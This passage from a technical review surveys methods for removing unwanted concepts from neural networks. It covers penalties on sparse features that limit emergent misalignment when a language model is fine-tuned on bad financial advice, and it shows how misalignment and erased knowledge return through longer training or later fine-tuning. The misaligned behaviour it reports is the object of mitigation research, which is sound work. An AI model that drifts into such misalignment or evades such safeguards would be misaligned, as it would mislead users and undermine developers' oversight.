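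| Removing the direction at test time | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

Across three network designs, the gradient penalty had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied for the highest in the other. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 5.5 points, the kind of loss that *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls "collateral damage".

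However, RR-ClArC avoids the problem of a changing network by freezing every layer up to the one that contains h. If those layers were trained, the direction could stop representing the concept. Dreyer and colleagues put h at the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-18, one of their networks, this leaves little to train beyond a linear head.

### Penalising sparse features directly

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, let the earlier layers train and penalise changes in the activations of selected sparse features. To choose the features, they compare a language model before and after it becomes misaligned, then keep those that can both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the misaligned version. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

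λ × ReLU(a − a₀)²

where a is the feature's current activation and a₀ its activation in the frozen copy. If a₀ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the penalty is 0.09λ, but if a falls to 0.3 there is none. For features that fall with misalignment, a and a₀ change places.

Applying the penalty to 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on bad financial advice lowered misalignment from 40% to 21% at λ = 1,000. At λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalising the same features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Across six subjects, λ = 13,000 cut misalignment by an average of 93% and performance on the intended task by 4%.

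Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, so the benefit depends on which features the developer penalises. Wu and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.

### Return during longer training

Those results come from one epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, misalignment was about 32%. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not come back.

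To find out how the misalignment was returning, the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, but it still returned. They then replaced the retrained model's layer-20 vector for each generated token with the original model's vector, leaving the later layers unchanged. This eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at layer 20, in directions that the penalty didn't cover. A new search found 20 features there with about 60% of the original set's average effect on misalignment. Penalising a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower during longer training.

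Gradient projection with a labelled direction shows a similar pattern in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' table, where misalignment rose from 0.6% to 3.3% in the second epoch. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs, though that is still a short test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training early as a simple remedy that can be combined with CAFT.

### Return after later fine-tuning

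A removed concept may also return when someone fine-tunes the finished model again. The evidence comes mostly from removing knowledge or artistic styles from generative models, not unwanted cues from classifiers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) removed 18 concepts from a language model with RMU or CRISP, which is based on sparse features, then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs about those concepts. Accuracy on the test questions recovered and had levelled off by the second epoch. The paragraphs left out the answers to those questions, so the recovery had to draw on knowledge still in the model.

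Image generators can relearn an erased style even faster. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) took six models from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style, and trained small add-on modules for 100 steps with one image per step. For five methods, the style was then detectable in more than 80% of generated images. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, still suppressed it in 72.5%.

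Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the new data doesn't contain it. In networks trained on logical formulas, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated formulas could restore erased ones, largely by reversing the weight changes that had erased them. A developer who fine-tunes a cleaned classifier for any reason should repeat the balanced test afterwards.

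How easily a concept returns may depend on how long the network has trained without it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a network on an artificial grammar with some rules deleted. The network soon stopped using those rules, but could still relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer fine-tuning, its internal representations of the rules had faded too, and it had lost most of that advantage.
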